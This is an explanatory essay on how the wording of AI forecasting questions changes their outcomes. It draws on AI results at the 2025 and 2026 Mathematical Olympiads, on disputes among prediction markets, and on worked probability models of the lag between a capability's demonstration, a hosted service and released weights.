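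The third test gives the earliest answer, but it needs a definition of "unaffiliated". A Glasswing partner doesn't work for Anthropic, but it depends on Anthropic for access and may hesitate to publish a bad result. Visitors to Arena are independent and get answers from models they couldn't otherwise use, so a loosely worded question might count a single anonymous vote. The researcher should require a named outsider who chose the tasks, ran the model and was free to publish the result. Tarn could meet this requirement in October 2027, five months before the public service opens, by letting one of its twenty architecture firms run such a test.

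## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: one result, different resolutions

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students from more than 100 countries. Contestants solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours, three per session, and must write complete proofs. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. In July 2025 the cutoff for a gold medal was 35 points, and two AI systems scored exactly that by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth.

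OpenAI announced its score on Saturday, July 19. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the companies' statements. OpenAI's experimental reasoning model had worked without tools or internet access and within the students' time limits. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind announced the same score on Monday for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The contest's graders had marked those proofs, and Dawn (2025) reported that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the result.

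The public could use neither system. OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics "for several months", according to the announcement that Willison reproduced. Google intended to let trusted testers try its model before offering it to AI Ultra subscribers.

The models that people could use were much weaker. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and pick the best one for human graders. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) gives the scores as 31.6% of the points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21.4% for xAI's Grok-4, both too low for a bronze medal.

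The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between such results. He pointed out that a student team would do far better if its leader gave it several days per problem, let the members work together or submitted only the best of six solutions. He declined to comment on any self-reported score whose method the developer had not disclosed in advance. His warning matters most for ranking systems, because the five proofs are correct regardless of how much computing was used to produce them.

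### The Grand Challenge and a bet

Several forecasting questions took their terms from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by mathematicians and computer scientists for an AI that could win a gold medal. Its draft rules held the AI to the students' time limits and barred internet access, but did not limit computing power. The AI would receive each problem in Lean, a proof-checking language, and would earn no partial credit. Its answer had to be a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. The AI also had to be open source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the contest.

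An early public release guards against cheating because the developer can't then adjust the system to the problems, and outsiders can rerun it to find out whether a person helped. When a participant on the challenge's forum suggested that the committee relax its rules after Google's success, Kevin Buzzard, one of the mathematicians behind the challenge, replied that he also wanted to promote open-source methods and proof-checking software, and that the intent had been "absolutely to demand" both. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, had already noted that Google's model didn't qualify because it was proprietary, and he objected to waiving agreed criteria afterwards. Another participant called the challenge "sort of dead".

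Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, foresaw this problem in November 2021 while arguing with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, about how fast AI would improve. Yudkowsky first put at least 16% on an AI meeting the challenge by 2025. When he noticed the open-source rule, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the claim fail even if the capability existed. He then restated his forecast as more than 16% that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

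Christiano published both forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave 8% to gold and 4% to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. He also calculated how much credit each of them would deserve. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence in his favor, because his 16% was twice Christiano's 8% (log₂ 2 = 1). If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit (log₂(0.92/0.84)), because both had expected that outcome.

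Christiano later replaced the early-release requirement with a looser condition, that the AI be built before the contest, meaning that the software was written, the computers existed and somebody had chosen the settings. The developer could not try a hundred systems and report the one that won, although a single system could write many proofs and choose among them. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. Outsiders can't easily check when a private system was finished, so he planned to give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest.

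OpenAI's result meets these conditions by the company's own account. Google's also meets them, and it was officially graded. Yudkowsky therefore had the better forecast on gold. Mowshowitz considered the outcome less clear-cut, because Christiano's main doubt had been about the hardest problem, and neither system solved Problem 6.

The two men also had different deadlines in mind. Yudkowsky had written "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system built before the July contest. Christiano thought he would have given 10% instead of 8% if developers had until December to attempt the 2025 problems. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such a late attempt, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

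### Seven questions about the same contest

The Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Another Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, did not require their acknowledgment and accepted any gold-level score that reliable publications reported within a month of the contest.

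Two smaller markets added a condition about access. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required the model to be publicly available, or described in detail in a public paper, before the contest. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required credible evidence that someone unaffiliated with the developer had used the model to produce the solutions. Its creator intended to count the outside safety testers of OpenAI's o3-mini as members of the public, but not Google's staff.

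The real-money markets named outside authorities. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize. Polymarket accepted a win in either the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize. Both markets' titles referred only to a gold medal.

The AIMO Prize also has openness rules. XTX Markets launched the $10 million fund in November 2023 to encourage the development of a publicly shared model that could win IMO gold. Half the money is for the first AI to perform at that level in a competition the prize's organizers have approved. Entrants must follow the prize's public sharing protocol before they receive the money, so a developer could in principle share its model after the competition, which the Grand Challenge does not allow. Google and OpenAI had not shared their models.

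Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) asked for a date instead. The table gives the declared result for the market that resolved on July 29 and the answer implied by the rules for the others.

| Question | Evidence required | Whose word settles it | Forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, the Yudkowsky–Christiano claim | Gold by an AI built before the contest | Yudkowsky or Christiano | 45% just before | Yes under Christiano's conditions; the price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement |
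| Manifold, any reported gold | A report by August 20 | Reliable publications | 52% before the result | Yes |
| Manifold, model published beforehand | Gold by a model already available or described in detail | Developers, reputable sources or papers | 5% to 9% after the result | No, unless a scaffold written later may help |
| Manifold, model publicly accessible beforehand | An unaffiliated person runs the model | The market's creator | — | Resolved no on July 29 |
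| Polymarket | Gold by December 31 | The Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | Near 30% | No; yes shares fell to 0.1 cents |
| Kalshi | Gold before January 1, 2026 | The Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | 30% | No, without their verification |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | Gold by an open-source AI | Metaculus staff | Median of June 21, 2026 | Still open |

Manifold also ran a "sweepstakes" copy of the Yudkowsky–Christiano market with cash prizes. The site annulled it in December 2024, seven months before the contest, so its "N/A" resolution is not a ruling on what OpenAI and Google did.

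Before the contest, a trader in the "any reported gold" market remarked that money markets were at 30% and Manifold was at 70%. Another trader replied that the money markets were "probably about an open source AI getting gold". The named sources support that explanation, since a private gold was enough for a yes on Manifold, while the money markets depended on two bodies that required openness. Some of the gap may have had other causes, because people who risk cash may differ from people who play with mana, and Manifold's 70% didn't last. The gap still gives a rough estimate of how much the openness rule mattered.

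Forecasts for the AIMO Prize are consistent with this. Shortly before the contest, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) showed a 17% chance that anyone would win the main prize in 2025, while the two broad Manifold markets were at about 50%.

Even traders in those markets underestimated what the laboratories had, because they were judging private systems by public ones. The Yudkowsky–Christiano market fell from 82% in early 2025 to 45%. Traders had seen leading language models score under 5% on the US national olympiad that spring, and one wrote that the best systems for proofs did not seem to be language models. Mowshowitz notes that on the eve of OpenAI's announcement, people were still citing the released models' mediocre scores as evidence of how limited AI was.

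Forecasts on the access questions then moved in the opposite direction, to later dates. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) had a median of December 2025 early in 2025, January 10, 2026 just before the contest, and July 7, 2026 in a later snapshot. The median for an open-source AI moved from June 21 to August 15, 2026. This is probably because a question that requires a model to be public before a contest can resolve yes only once a year, and the public models had just missed their chance. The later dates are therefore poor evidence that technical progress had slowed, especially as they followed two gold-level results.

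The yes on "any reported gold" was also weaker evidence of progress than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If a medium-hard problem had replaced one of the easy ones, the same systems might have missed gold. The medal threshold would probably have fallen too, but the answer to a yes-or-no question about a medal still depends on which problems the setters choose.

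### A scaffold written after the contest

Within days of the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could already use, had solved the same five problems. They had built a scaffold around the unmodified model, and traders had to decide whether a public model with a new scaffold still counted as a public AI.

Huang and Yang built the scaffold because Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on thinking before it answers, which they found too few for a typical IMO problem. The model first writes a solution, then gets a new budget of thinking tokens to improve it. Next the same model acts as a verifier and lists the faults, separating errors that break the proof from steps that need more justification. It then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The scaffold accepts a proof only after it has passed the verifier five times. If the verifier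 missed a particular error 30% of the time, independently on each reading, the chance of missing it all five times would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

A trader asked Lovre, the creator of the "publicly accessible" market, whether this result counted. Lovre said no, objecting that the researchers had given the model hints and had sampled one solution 20 times. In the market on models published beforehand, another trader found a footnote about small hints for Problems 1 and 2. That trader also argued that the result should not count unless someone had announced the scaffold before the contest, but admitted having a stake in the answer.

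Lovre argued more broadly that once the solutions are online, people who write prompts know what a good answer looks like and can steer the model toward it, even unintentionally. In the extreme case, he wrote, a prompt that contains the solutions will make any model "solve" all six problems. Results can mislead even without explicit hints. Suppose a team tries 20 scaffolds on the published problems, each with an independent 10% chance of reaching gold by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a paper about a successful scaffold may not mention the other 19.

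The hints alone were a good reason to reject the July result, because they were specific to the problems and came from people. Google had also put "general hints and tips" about IMO problems into its model's instructions, but it could write those without seeing the exam. Repeated sampling is a weaker objection, because students can throw away drafts too, and Christiano's conditions let a system write many proofs as long as it picks the one to submit.

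The trader who had raised the paper also asked whether Lovre should give people time to try clever prompts on older models. The request was reasonable, because Lovre resolved the market on July 29, only nine days after the Olympiad ended. He relied on MathArena's tests, which he considered a fair measure of the public models, and he doubted that any prompt written without knowledge of the solutions could close such a large gap.

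Later evidence weakened that argument. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Huang and Yang reported that the scaffold also solved five problems with Grok-4 and with OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data might have included the solutions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the contest. More importantly, MathArena ran the scaffold with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest held after the researchers published their code. The model scored 94.5% with the scaffold, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without the scaffold, which would have placed it 92nd.

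Nobody could have fitted the scaffold to problems that did not yet exist, so much of the improvement must have been real. The test doesn't prove that the scaffold would win gold at a fresh IMO, since Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had done much better on the university contest than on the Olympiad. Lovre had proposed a test that would prove it, which was to run one of the 2025 models with the exact same prompts on the 2026 problems. If it won gold or came close, he would admit his error and pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would have won.

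The underlying difficulty was his market's rule, which required the "AI model" to be accessible beforehand but did not mention scaffolds. Gemini 2.5 Pro met that condition, and Huang and Yang don't work for Google. But the question was also whether the public would be able to produce gold-level solutions "once the problems are posted online", and on that day the model was available but the finished scaffold was not. A question about what the public could do during the contest should require the complete system to be public by then. If the question is instead about the most an existing model can do, it should allow later scaffolds but test them on problems their developers have not seen.

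### Open models and the 2026 contest

Developers of models with released weights soon began using the 2025 problems as a test. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so that November in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). In March 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported that a small NVIDIA model had solved the first five problems with a scaffold taken from DeepSeek's work. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. A human expert reviewed its proofs and found some longer than necessary.

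If that score is sound, a small downloadable gold-level system followed a private one by about eight months. But the solutions had been online throughout that period, so the model might have been trained on them. Neither model could have changed the answer to a 2025 question that required release before the contest.

At the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, seven of the 666 students got full marks. Two Chinese companies' AI systems also got the full 42 points, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from Xiaohongshu, the social media company also known as RedNote. The companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade human intervention and the IMO's organizers did the grading, according to GMA Network. The company also told reporters that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score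 under official judging, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

For questions about openly released AI, a lower-scoring result mattered more. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that official graders gave 30 points, one more than the 29 needed for gold. The system received full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA published the weights, training data, code and submitted proofs.

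The system combines three versions of a large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. They write 384 proofs of each problem, and two of the versions judge every proof 16 times. A proof passes only if they judge it complete and correct all 16 times. Otherwise the system revises its best attempts, for up to eight rounds. It found all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes, although the whole run used about 4,800 hours of processor time on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Outsiders with enough hardware can repeat the run, which nobody outside OpenAI or Google could do with the 2025 systems.

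The official grades also show why it matters who does the marking. The system's own verifier and a separate panel of AI models both put its total at about 32 points, because they gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6. The gold threshold was 31, so a company that relied on AI graders would have announced a gold medal that the official graders would have refused.

NVIDIA left the system running past the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours, it produced a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave 4 points out of 7. That would have raised the total to 33, but the later attempt can't count if the forecasting question applies the students' time limits.

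The NVIDIA result would still have failed the Grand Challenge. Without partial credit, its four complete solutions are worth 28 points, one short of gold. Its proofs were also in ordinary language, which does not meet the formal-proof rule. The base model was already generally available, but the two specially trained versions were not released until the report came out in September. A system from the company Harmonic had met the formal-proof rule a year earlier. *Aristotle* (2025) describes how it produced computer-checked proofs of five problems from the 2025 contest, after people had translated the problem statements by hand. But Harmonic had not released that system before the contest.

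| Grand Challenge rule | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Harmonic, 2025 | NVIDIA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that a computer can check | No | Yes | No |
| Gold without partial credit | Yes, 35 points | Yes, five complete solutions | No, 28 points against a threshold of 29 |
| Open source and public before the contest | No | No | In part at best |

The Metaculus question on an open-source AI is harder to settle than its title suggests. NVIDIA's entry is a strong candidate if "open-source" means that people can now download and rerun the system that won. But if the question follows the Grand Challenge's rules, the entry fails the timing and formal-proof requirements and falls one point short of the required score.

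Polymarket had meanwhile opened a market for 2026, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, with the same two sources as before. Yes shares traded at 82 cents in June, about a month before the contest. After two AI systems had achieved perfect scores under official grading, the market showed a chance of 15% to 22%. Only about $10,000 was traded in total, so neither price is a precise estimate. The fall still makes sense under the rules, because the market could resolve to yes only if the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize showed that an AI had won. The commentary on Polymarket's page gives a different reason, that only people under 20 can be official contestants. If that were decisive, no AI could ever win, and the June price would already have been a mistake.

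## How much the choice changes the probability

Before the 2025 Olympiad, one set of traders gave an AI about a 70% chance of winning gold, while another set gave about 30% to a version of the question that only an openly shared system was likely to satisfy. A forecaster who already has a probability for a demonstration can calculate how far to lower it for criteria that require a public service or released weights by estimating the release lag and the chance that no release ever comes.

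### From a demonstration to a release

Suppose the deadline is *D* months away. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability density of the first demonstration's date, so that *f*(*t*)d*t* is the chance that it falls in a very short interval d*t* at time *t*. A demonstration at time *t* leaves *D* − *t* months for the release. Let *G*(*D* − *t*) be the chance that the lag is no longer than that, assuming a release comes at all, and let *q* now stand for the chance that none ever does. Multiplying these chances and adding them up over every possible date gives

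P(available by *D*) = (1 − *q*) ∫₀ᴰ *f*(*t*) *G*(*D* − *t*) d*t*

The formula assumes that an early demonstration and a late one have the same prospects of release.

The calculation is much simpler if the lag is always the same length. With a lag of exactly four months, a service opens by the deadline only if the demonstration comes at least four months before the deadline. The probability that a service opens in time is then the chance of a demonstration by month *D* − 4, multiplied by 1 − *q*.

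For the fire-safety question, suppose a forecaster puts 60% on a demonstration within 12 months, and that the chance of a demonstration in the next month stays the same until one happens. The chance of no demonstration in 12 months is 40%, so the chance of none in a single month is 0.4^(1/12), or 92.6%. The monthly chance of a demonstration is therefore 7.4%, and the chance of one within *t* months is 1 − 0.4^(*t*/12).

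If a hosted service opens four months after the demonstration, the demonstration has to come in the first eight months for the service to open within twelve. The chance of that is 1 − 0.4^(8/12), or about 46%. If the weights are released nine months after the demonstration, it has to come in the first three months, and the chance is about 20%. If there is also a 15% chance that the service never opens, the 46% falls to 0.85 × 46%, or 39%.

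| Months to the deadline | Demonstration | Service, four-month lag | Service, four-month lag and 15% chance of never opening | Weights, nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37% | 14% | 12% | 0% |
| 12 | 60% | 46% | 39% | 20% |
| 24 | 84% | 78% | 67% | 68% |
| 60 | 99% | 99% | 84% | 98% |

The difference between the demonstration and weights columns is the chance that the demonstration comes in the last nine months before the deadline. With a year to go, the difference is 40 percentage points. It is only one point with five years to go, because the demonstration will almost certainly have happened well before those last nine months. It is largest, at about 50 points, when the time left equals the nine-month lag.

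A longer deadline makes no difference if the developer never opens the service. At 60 months the lag barely lowers the forecast, but the 15% chance that the service never opens still brings it down to 84%. Someone forecasting five years ahead should therefore spend more effort estimating whether anyone will release the system than how many months the release will take.

The gap also depends on how fast the forecaster expects progress to be. If the 60% chance applied to ten years instead of one, the probabilities at five years would be 37% for a demonstration and 32% for weights. The choice would then matter less than most people's uncertainty about the technology.

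The calculation depends on the spread of the lag as well as its average. If half of all developers publish weights on the day of the demonstration and the other half take 18 months, the average is still nine months, but the chance of weights being published within a year is half of 60%, or 30%, instead of 20%.

### How long releases have taken

Real lags do vary about that much. The table gives the time from the first public demonstration to a release.

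| System | First shown | What came out | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 14, 2019 | Weights, November 5, 2019 | 264 days |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 30, 2020 | Code and weights, July 15, 2021 | 227 days |
| Minerva | June 30, 2022 | Nothing | Never released |
| Sora | February 15, 2024 | Hosted service, December 9, 2024 | 298 days |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | Weights, the same day | None |
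| o3 | December 20, 2024 | Hosted service, April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | Weights, the same day | None |
| gpt-oss | August 5, 2025 | Weights, the same day | None |
| AI co-mathematician | May 8, 2026 | Nothing by late May 2026 | At least 20 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | Hosted service the same day, weights on July 27 | None for the service, 11 days for the weights |
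| Mistral Large 4 | October 6, 2026 | Hosted preview the same day, weights on October 29 | None for the preview, 23 days for the weights |

GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a long lag because the company feared misuse and released it in stages. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the final stage. The smallest version had been public since February, and larger ones followed in May and August. The largest version's text was only slightly more convincing than the August version's. Readers in a Cornell University study gave them credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, according to OpenAI. For a question about convincing machine-written text, the lag of about six months to the August release would be a better figure than the 264 days to the final one.

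The released product may not be the system in the demonstration. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) introduced Sora Turbo, a new version of the company's video generator that was much faster than the one previewed in February. Subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area couldn't use it at launch, so their lag was longer than 298 days. The product had closed by April 26, 2026. A forecaster asking when British film-makers could rely on the service would need a different lag from the one in the table.

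The zeros in the table can also be misleading. OpenAI announced GPT-4 and opened it to subscribers on the same day in March 2023, but it reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and other work before the release. A criterion that accepted a demonstration would not have resolved the question to yes any sooner, because OpenAI kept the finished model private during those months.

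Eleven systems chosen because their dates are well known can't supply a reliable average, because famous delays are overrepresented. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) warns that the five releases he dates, which include GPT-2 and Kimi K3, can't show how common each pattern is. A list of commercial models has the opposite bias. For most of the models Epoch AI lists, the publication and release dates are the same or nearly so, because companies usually announce a product when they are ready to sell it. A research system that never becomes a product may not be on the list.

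For a question about an ordinary chatbot upgrade, the commercial models are the better comparison, and the lag between demonstration and hosted service is probably close to zero. Questions about an AI doing something for the first time more often depend on research systems like Minerva, o3 and the Olympiad models of 2025. For those, it is more reasonable to assume a lag of several months and a real chance that the system won't be released.

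### The chance that no release comes

Minerva and the AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research, were both still unreleased when their records ended. Minerva is stronger evidence for a high *q* because Google has had more than four years to release it. Epoch AI's list marked the co-mathematician "Unreleased" less than a month after the system's publication, so we know only that its lag was longer than that. Counting every such system as "never released" would make *q* too high, and leaving them all out would make it too low.

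The right value of *q* also rises as time passes without a launch. Suppose Tarn has shown its video, and a forecaster puts 15% on no service ever opening. The forecaster thinks that if one does open, every lag from zero to 12 months is equally likely. After six months without a launch, half of the possible launch dates have passed, and the chance that the service never opens is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5), or 26%. After nine months it is 41%.

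Developers may be especially likely to withhold the systems that forecasters most want to know about. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who clearly answered whether companies would release such models, half expected companies to keep them internal and 20% expected public deployment. One participant thought that a company would train a large model, keep it private, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it.

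Twenty opinions are too few to establish an exact number, but they suggest that 15% is low for this kind of capability. With a *q* of 50%, the chance of a service within a year in the fire-safety example would be 23% instead of 39%. Given the participant's prediction about cheaper models, a forecaster also has to decide how much weaker a public version can be and still count.

Access can also differ between countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organization GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. A forecaster can't use the 11% as *q* for a European question, because it counts both delayed and withheld releases. The delay can depend on the form of access too. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached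 the EU 71 days late, but software developers there could use the model at the same time as Americans.

GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that the companies had delayed or withheld in either market. But the companies gave several models only to selected organizations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. A forecaster who relied on the older record would therefore give too much weight to European regulation and too little to a company's decision to limit access to selected users, whatever the market.

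### How far open models trail closed ones

For a question about released weights from any developer, the time open models take to match closed ones is a better guide than one company's history. Epoch AI's latest overall estimate, from May 29, 2026, is an average of four months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

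For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open model so far and looked for the latest date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It allowed for uncertainty by resampling the benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. The test was generous, because an open model had plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher central estimate, the average lag would have been six months.

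Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. And the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models, so the index can't include them.

The lag between open and closed models differs by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test on photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, where open models trailed by about seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on hacking and other computer-security work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI systems can complete. Someone forecasting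 misuse should use the computer-security figure, which is 50% longer than the overall average.

A more recent calculation gives a shorter lag for the best open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

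By December 3, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The lag had grown only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. Epoch AI's average is longer than the lag of a strong new release partly because it also includes the days spent waiting for the next one. A forecast of what will be downloadable on a fixed date should use an average over all days, because that date is unlikely to be a release day.

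All these estimates start from a closed model's release, so a forecaster who starts from a demonstration has to add the time between the demonstration and the release. For o3, that was four months. Adding Epoch AI's four to six months from service to comparable open weights gives a total of eight to ten months. The nine-month lag in the worked example is in the middle of that range.

The full wait was longer for o3. One forecaster predicted in 2024 that open models would "effectively" reach o3's level on modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this "False, but close", because DeepSeek V3.2 scored about as well as o3 but came out in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI dates V3.2 to December 1, 2025, 229 days after o3's release and 346 days after its demonstration. Based on scores alone, the prediction would have been correct if its deadline had been one quarter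 later.

The wait is longer for someone without a data center. Commey notes that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialized processors to run it, so a small hospital would have to wait for a model it could run on its own equipment. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best AI systems within a year, so a forecast for that hospital might need to allow up to a year instead of the four to six months for open models in general.

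### When another developer releases first

The company that demonstrates a capability may not be the one that releases it. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that more than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2. That month saw the release of one replication, OpenGPT-2, which was built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. A question about whether OpenAI would release the weights of its largest GPT-2 model would have resolved yes in November, but a question about whether anyone would release a comparable model could have resolved yes in August.

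Commey combines several possible sources by adding their monthly rates, which works if the rates are constant and the sources are independent. Suppose Tarn has demonstrated its system and would take ten months on average to open a service, a rate of 1/10 per month. If rivals together have a rate of 1/15, the combined rate is 1/10 + 1/15 = 1/6, and the average wait for the first service is six months. A forecaster who looked only at Tarn would overestimate the wait by four months.

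Rivals also reduce the chance that no company releases a service. If there is a 15% chance that Tarn never opens one, and independently a 40% chance that no rival ever does, the chance that nobody does is 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%. But the two are probably not independent. If Tarn withholds its system because it would help arsonists, its rivals may do the same, and one government order can stop several companies at once. So 6% is more likely too low than too high. A rival's system must also match Tarn's at the task in the question, and a system with a similar score on a general index may still be unable to read a hospital's drawings.

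### False yeses and false noes

The calculation so far assumes that every demonstration is genuine. If some are not, a criterion that accepts demonstrations can produce a *false yes*, when the question resolves yes but nobody has the capability. A criterion that requires a release can produce a *false no*, when somebody has the capability but the question resolves no.

Let *p* be the chance of a genuine demonstration before the deadline, and *s* the chance that the resolver accepts it. Let *u* be the chance that the resolver accepts a false or inflated claim if no genuine demonstration has taken place. Then

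P(yes) = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*

With *p* at 60%, *s* at 100% and *u* at 10%, the question has a 64% chance of resolving yes, and 4 of those 64 percentage points come from false claims. For a much harder task, with *p* at 5%, the chance falls to 14.5%, and 9.5 of those 14.5 points come from false claims. About two-thirds of yes resolutions would then be wrong, even though developers are as honest and the resolver as careful as before.

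Estimating the chance of a real capability from the market price requires reversing the calculation. If *s* is 100%, then *p* = (P(yes) − *u*) / (1 − *u*), so with *u* at 10%, a price of 14.5% implies a 5% chance of a real capability.

A price can also be close to the true probability when the question has a substantial chance of resolving incorrectly. Suppose *p* is 60% and *u* is 10%, but the resolver rejects one genuine demonstration in ten. The chance of a yes is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, only two points below the true 60%. But the question has a 10% chance of resolving incorrectly, made up of a 6% chance of a false no and a 4% chance of a false yes.

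The next table compares the two errors for someone who wants to know whether the capability exists within 12 months. It assumes that *s* is 100%, *u* is 10%, and a service has a four-month lag and a 15% chance of never opening. It leaves out false yeses from public services because customers can test those services.

| Chance of a genuine demonstration | Chance of a false yes if a demonstration is enough | Chance of a false no if the criteria require a service |
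|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 21% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 2% |

When the capability is likely, accepting demonstrations gives far fewer wrong answers than requiring a hosted service. Requiring a service does better only if the chance of accepting a false claim exceeds 53%. When the capability is unlikely, requiring a service does better once that chance exceeds about 2%. A surprising announcement therefore needs stronger evidence than an expected one, even from the same developer.

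The type of evidence also changes *u*. It is close to zero for a proof that independent programs have checked, and much higher for a score that only the developer can produce, as with Shumer's first announcement of Reflection 70B. A forecaster can roughly estimate *u* from how often similar announcements have failed when outsiders tested them.

These percentages treat both errors as equally bad, but often one is worse. The hospital's head of security might accept several false alarms to avoid missing one real system. She also needs to know how likely it is that a developer has demonstrated the capability even though the question resolved no. In the 60% example, that chance is 35% if the question asked about a public service and 50% if it required weights with a nine-month lag.

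### What the Olympiad prices implied

Two market prices can give a rough estimate of how much an access rule matters. Manifold traders put the chance of a reported gold medal for any AI at 70%, and traders on the money markets put the chance of a yes at 30%. A gold and a yes together can't be more likely than a yes alone, so the chance of a yes given a gold is at most 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. Someone who held both beliefs would have thought that an AI gold was more likely than not to fail the money markets' requirements.

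The 43% is a maximum because *B* could have happened without *A*. The Manifold market required a report by August 20, while the money markets ran until the end of December. Polymarket would also have accepted a win in the AIMO Prize, which might have come in a different competition. The 30% includes the probability of these cases, so the probability of *A* and *B* both happening is lower than 30%.

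Even the maximum is approximate, because the calculation is strictly valid only for one consistent set of beliefs, and these prices came from different groups of traders. Using Manifold's later 52% raises the maximum to 58%. Comparing Metaculus's 17% for the AIMO Prize with the 50% on Manifold's two broad markets lowers it to 34%.

The probabilities in the fire-safety example imply that a demonstration within the year has a 65% chance of leading to a service by the deadline (39 / 60) and a 33% chance of leading to released weights (20 / 60). The Olympiad figures are closer to the 33%, as expected given that the rules required openness. However, a long lag and a refusal to release would have produced the same low price on the money markets, so the figures can't be used to tell them apart.

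### Forecasting the lag itself

A separate question about the lag could help distinguish between those two explanations. Researchers who drew up AI questions for the funder Open Philanthropy proposed one about the delay between the first AI able to automate 65% of current work and a free, open-source program of equal ability. They gave it their highest rating for importance but marked it as impossible to resolve with reasonable effort. The main difficulty is dating the first such system, since a laboratory may not reveal when it had one, and people would argue over what share of work it could automate.

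A lag question is easier to settle if it starts from a public event and uses a named test. An example is "After a developer first reports 80% on this benchmark, how many months will pass before a model with released weights scores 80%?" Forecasters would divide their probability among lags of up to five years and "not within five years". Their answers would supply *G* and most of what a forecaster needs for *q*, and could be combined with any forecast of the demonstration date. Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the launch of its hosted service, the release of its weights, and when a particular group of users can use it. These records would give forecasters a better starting point than a few well-known delays.

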